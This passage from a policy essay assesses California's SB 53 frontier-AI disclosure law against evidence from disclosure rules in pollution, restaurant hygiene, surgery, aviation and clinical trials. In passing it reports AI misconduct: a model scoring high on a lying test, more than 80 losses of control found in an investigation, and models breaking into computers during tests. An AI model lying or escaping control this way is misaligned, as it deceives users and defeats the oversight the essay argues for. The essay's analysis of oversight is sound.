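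An example from before the law took effect shows why a company might prefer vague wording. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score exceeded it. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. If SB 53 had been in force, xAI would have risked a fine over its precise promise, but not over a promise to "consider" honesty.

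OpenAI's Governance Framework is a partial exception, since it attaches safeguards to its tiers. It also led to the allegation about missing tiers. A competitor's lawyers could easily conclude, wrongly, that making specific commitments is too great a legal risk.

### "Trust but verify" and its critics

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the most thorough defence of SB 53's approach. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out the principles behind the law.

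Some argue that legislators face an evidence dilemma: acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that later laws will need. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the results, while public bodies check their claims.

Singer and colleagues consider the law unfinished and want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They leave open how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the law should cover, and how officials should sort through incident reports. One writer of their report now works at Anthropic, another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser at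 OpenAI, though all three finished their work on the report before moving.

In the law's first year, California did better at making companies publish information than at verifying it. The Midas Project could spot the missing tiers only because OpenAI had published a framework to compare with its system cards, which is a benefit of the law. But no official has said publicly whether the omission was a breach. The state learned of more than 80 losses of control while investigating OpenAI, after the most serious known case had fallen outside the reporting rule, and it says it still can't get a full account. If California struggles to verify a company's claims with a subpoena, it will not be able to verify them with the short summaries that SB 53 provides.

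Gallagher thinks disclosure alone is too weak because the law sets few minimum standards for a framework, nobody independent checks that a company has followed its framework, and a company can weaken the framework when it becomes inconvenient. The fines are also small. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly close to $20 billion a year, so the maximum fine for one violation equaled about 26 minutes of revenue.

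Gallagher expects auditors to solve only the second problem, and prefers a system proposed by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under it, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, and competing private bodies that it licenses and supervises would work out the technical methods. Gallagher works with the Midas Project and so has a stake in how people interpret the group's cases.

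Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive standards may be a strength while the technology is changing so fast. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute has made a similar argument. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards, but objects to letting companies write the standards they have to meet.

The first year's cases suggest several fixes to the law. California could require developers to publish a rating in every risk category their frameworks name, and to report any case in which their models break into someone else's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt. It could also authorize an official to rule on a disputed passage in a framework before a model is released. The speed of change is a weak argument against these fixes.

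## What disclosure rules did in other industries

Researchers can't tell from the first year of California's SB 53 whether the law changed what developers do, because no similar group of developers was exempt. Nobody has run a controlled study of a disclosure rule for AI. In other industries, rules have sometimes covered some firms and exempted similar ones, which lets economists estimate the rules' effects. In such a natural experiment, they subtract the change among exempt firms from the change among covered firms and attribute the difference to the rule. If covered firms cut their pollution by 12% and exempt firms cut theirs by 5%, the estimated effect is a cut of 7 percentage points. This method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the rule.

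### Toxic chemicals

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Many US factories must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The law doesn't require the factories to release less. By 2010 the inventory covered about 650 chemicals and almost 21,000 facilities, and reported releases had fallen by 30% since 2001, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *EPA's Toxics Release Inventory doesn't offer full picture of pollution*.

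This drop in reported releases is weak evidence that disclosure works. There is no comparison group, factories also had to obey other pollution rules, and a recession cut production towards the end of the period. The figures are also doubtful. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* explains that the law doesn't require factories to monitor their releases. Factories without suitable measurements may report "reasonable estimates", so a factory could report a reduction just by changing how it estimates.

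Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared factories' reports with readings from EPA air monitors. When factories reported large reductions, the monitors did not always show similar ones. Young (2004), in *Monitoring pollution*, described a study suggesting that actual emissions of some carcinogens were four to five times the inventory's figures. Errors can also overstate the danger. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that the data were wrong.

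### Carbon emissions

The evidence is much better for carbon reporting in the UK. Since October 2013, listed companies incorporated there have had to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies from other European countries between 2009 and 2018. All of them already reported the direct emissions of their larger European sites to the EU's carbon market, and accredited outsiders verified the figures, so the study had the same reliable measure for both groups before and after the rule.

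The UK companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. This is surprising because the rule revealed little new information. Anyone could already have looked up a company's sites and added up their emissions, and more than two thirds of the UK companies were already giving figures to a voluntary project. Downar and colleagues suggest that a single total in the annual report acted as a "pillory". They cite a similar finding that mine safety improved after US companies had to include their mines' already public safety records in their financial reports. Grewal's *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting* also found that companies that had been voluntarily disclosing their emissions reduced them once reporting became compulsory.

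An earlier version of the study by Downar and colleagues put the reduction at 14–18% rather than 8%, so the estimate depends a good deal on how researchers select and analyse the data. It also covers only direct emissions in Europe, which a company could lower by buying electricity instead of burning its own fuel. The companies also had to pay for their emissions under the carbon market, so disclosure may have less effect where firms have no financial reason to improve.

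A US rule shows how firms can improve a reported figure without improving overall. Since 2010, sites that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions for publication. NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021) summarizes a study of power plants by Yang, Muller and Liang. The covered plants cut their emission rates by 7%, and those owned by the largest listed companies cut them by 11%. But companies that also owned smaller, exempt plants appeared to shift production to them, and emission rates at those plants rose by 25–56%. In a later version of the study, Yang, Muller and Liang report no reduction across whole companies, as opposed to individual plants.

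*Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) studied the same rule across thousands of industrial sites and found that emissions fell by 7.9%. This seems to be because managers compared their sites with those of their peers and worried about future legislation. Measuring emissions without publishing them seems to have had no effect. A voluntary US government registry, examined in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, did worse. It let companies choose what to report, so they could announce reductions while their total emissions rose. Companies that stayed out of the registry cut their emissions more.

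### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades in January 1998. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, and most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display the card in the window. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported three effects:

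- Inspection scores rose by about 5%, after allowing for changes in the scoring rules.
- Customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants that had to display an A and by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Before the cards, changes in a restaurant's score had not affected its revenue.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%, compared with the rest of California and with other digestive illnesses.

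After the cards were introduced, a suspicious number of restaurants scored exactly 90, and Jin and Leslie thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to raise an 89 to an A. The higher scores therefore could not prove that kitchens were cleaner, and the case for a real improvement depended heavily on the hospital data.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found another explanation for the fall in admissions. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state a few years earlier, apparently because of contamination at a single egg ranch, and cases were already falling when Los Angeles began grading restaurants. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues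 applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, they found an equally large "effect", even though the region had not introduced grading.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply with the same main title, defended their finding of a decline in Los Angeles relative to northern and central California, but accepted that the decline was not significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that such an effect should have appeared in Los Angeles first and spread gradually, since inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. The drop instead appeared in ten counties at once, so the outbreak seems the better explanation.

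Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects of grading on scores or revenue, so customers probably did use the grades. The health benefit is unproven, but nearly 30 places adopted restaurant grading after the original study, and officials or commentators cited that study's health finding in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

The grades also became less informative. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. NBC 7 San Diego later found scores of 90 or more in 96.4% of inspections in Los Angeles and 99.2% in San Diego. Whether kitchens had become cleaner or inspectors more lenient, customers could no longer learn much from an A. A warning reserved for the worst restaurants may work better. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that posting hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers'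 intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert reduced those intentions by another 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second.

### Heart surgery

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on the outcomes of heart bypass surgery, so that patients could choose safer hospitals and surgeons. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) used national data on older Medicare patients and found that the report cards led surgeons and hospitals to be selective about which patients they treated. According to a summary of the 2003 version, hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the cards didn't cover.

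A hospital can look safer by turning away its sickest patients, even if more people die as a result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it operates on 90 patients with a 2% risk of death and ten with a 20% risk. On average, 3.8 of the 100 die, for a published death rate of 3.8%. If the hospital turns away the ten sickest, its rate falls to 2%. But if those ten have a 40% risk of death without surgery, an average of 5.8 of the original 100 die. Officials can adjust the published rate for how ill patients are, but surgeons can see warning signs that the adjustment misses.

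The report cards had benefits too. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. But on balance, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients. They concluded that the cards had left patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

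Keeping surgeons' report cards private would reduce the temptation to select patients who improve their scores, but it might also stop the report cards from improving care. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reviews this research and concludes that report cards improve quality only when they are public.

### Confidential reports from pilots

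American aviation has a successful confidential reporting scheme, though it collects a different kind of information. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake there and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

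The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, set up a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to an agency that could punish them, so NASA, which has no power over their licences, took over the reports in 1976. NASA's staff remove identifying details, look for hazards, send out warnings and add the reports to a public database. They now receive roughly 100,000 reports a year.

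The FAA also offers limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the agency can still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. It also excludes pilots whom the agency has found in violation during the previous five years. This gives eligible pilots a personal reason to report mistakes that nobody else may have noticed.

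The number of reports shows that people will use a reporting scheme that offers immunity, but not that the scheme has prevented crashes. There is no comparison group, and flying has become safer for many other reasons. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because a rise in reports may only mean that more pilots know about the immunity.

### Clinical trials and weak enforcement

A strict law may achieve little if nobody enforces it. A 2007 US law requires the organizations responsible for many clinical trials to post their results on a public website, usually within a year of finishing. The government can fine violators more than $10,000 a day. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Regulators had not yet fined anyone. Drug and device companies did better than universities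 and hospitals, perhaps because they have compliance staff and need the regulator's approval for their products.

Another rule in medicine may have had more effect. Researchers increasingly have to register a trial's main outcome before they begin, which makes it harder to measure many things and then emphasize the best result. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large, government-funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 57% reported a significant benefit, compared with 8% of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the difference, but it suggests that being able to choose an outcome afterwards had made treatments look better than they were.

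### When disclosure changed conduct

The more successful rules gave people a measure they could compare across firms, reached an audience that could reward or punish those firms, and included some check on accuracy.

| Rule | Comparable measure | Audience able to act | Check on accuracy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Residents, investors, journalists | Weak, since factories may estimate | Reported releases fell, and real ones fell by less in some cases |
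| UK carbon reporting | Tons of emissions | Investors, customers, staff | Strong, through the carbon market | Emissions fell by about 8% |
| US power plants | Emissions per plant above a threshold | Mainly shareholders | Strong, with extensive official data | Covered plants improved, but whole companies did not |
| Los Angeles restaurants | One letter | Customers at the door | Regular inspections, lenient near the A grade | Scores and revenue responded, with no proven health benefit |
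| Bypass surgery | Patient outcomes | Patients and their doctors | Official records, with imperfect adjustment for illness | Hospitals avoided some of the sickest patients |

Downar and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Hombach and Sellhorn that adds another condition, that managers must be able to improve the result. Meeting all these conditions still doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Bypass surgery largely met them, but its report cards did harm because hospitals could improve their results more easily by changing which patients they treated than by improving care. A strong audience makes this worse by giving firms more reason to improve the reported number however they can. Phillip Leslie, one of the economists behind the original restaurant study, similarly warned in a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article that health insurers might change their behaviour to earn the best grade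 even if the criteria were poor.

AI developers have similar options. A company can keep its riskiest work on models used only in-house, much as electricity firms moved production to exempt plants. It can remove a test from its framework because that test is the most likely to produce an alarming score, as a surgeon might turn away a difficult patient. xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking scored just under the company's own limit for lying, which may parallel the restaurants that scored exactly 90. One such score doesn't prove manipulation, but a cluster of them across companies would be suspicious.

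### How well the comparison fits frontier AI

**A comparable measure.** AI does not currently meet this condition. A hacking score depends on how the company ran the test, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide is the same at every company. Hacking tests also soon become too easy to measure progress. Downar and colleagues could use one measure for ten years, but GPT-6.2 Astra has already beaten the UK institute's hardest simulated network. A regulator could standardize how companies run and report tests, and give each new test to a few older models as well. Results from different years would then overlap, so outsiders could follow progress even after a test became too easy.

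Disclosure is more useful when the people who see it can act on it. A diner who sees a C hygiene grade can eat elsewhere. A bank can choose a safer model for its own staff, but that won't protect it from criminals using a different one. AI is more like pollution, where many of the people at risk are not the firm's customers and depend on regulators, insurers or investors to act for them. The larger pollution cuts at power plants owned by listed companies suggest that shareholders can help, though AI investors also reward the abilities that create the danger.

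Capability disclosure may also push rivals in the wrong direction. A factory that learns it pollutes more than its peers has a reason to clean up, but a developer that learns its models are worse at hacking than its rivals' may speed up development. Publishing comparable information about safeguards is therefore more likely to make developers compete on safety than publishing capabilities alone.

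**A check on accuracy** Los Angeles needed about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003. Frontier developers release far fewer models, so a government could plausibly test every important one, but each test takes far more work than a kitchen inspection and depends on the developer's cooperation. SB 53 provides for no such tests. Its ban on misleading statements deters developers only if somebody can discover that a statement is misleading, and the clinical trial law shows how little a large potential fine may achieve if regulators don't impose it.

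The small number of frontier AI developers makes supervision easier and research harder. Downar and colleagues had only 24 companies in their UK group, and there are fewer frontier developers than that. Most of them are subject to the same laws, watch each other closely and change their products every few months, so researchers will struggle to find a comparison group. Anonymity is much harder to provide than in aviation, where NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. An AI version of the aviation scheme might work better for individual employees, who could report near misses to a body that doesn't regulate their company. Any immunity would need careful limits, since a company shouldn't be able to excuse a reckless release by reporting it.

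**Rare and severe harms.** Ho and colleagues began their work while planning a randomized trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and its surrounding county. They found that hospital admissions varied so much by chance that even a 20% reduction would be hard to detect. AI disasters would be far rarer than food poisoning. Suppose one would happen every ten years on average, and a disclosure law halved the rate. The chance of a decade without a disaster would rise from 37% to 61%, so a decade without one would be weak evidence that the law had worked.

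Researchers will have to study more frequent events, such as attempted break-ins during tests, the time companies take to fix weak safeguards, or the number of releases they delay. Companies can also manipulate these more easily. If a law judged developers by how few near misses they reported, they would have a reason to look less hard for them. Aviation avoids some of this problem by rewarding reports of near misses.

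AI developers have a better reason for secrecy than restaurants or factories do. A poor hygiene grade doesn't help anyone harm a restaurant's customers, but a detailed account of how a model broke into a browser could help criminals do the same. Yet Tomar's results and the research on surgeons both suggest that measurement without publication may not change behaviour. The sensible compromise is to publish the rating, the test conditions and the safeguards, and to share the method of attack only with those who can fix the flaw.
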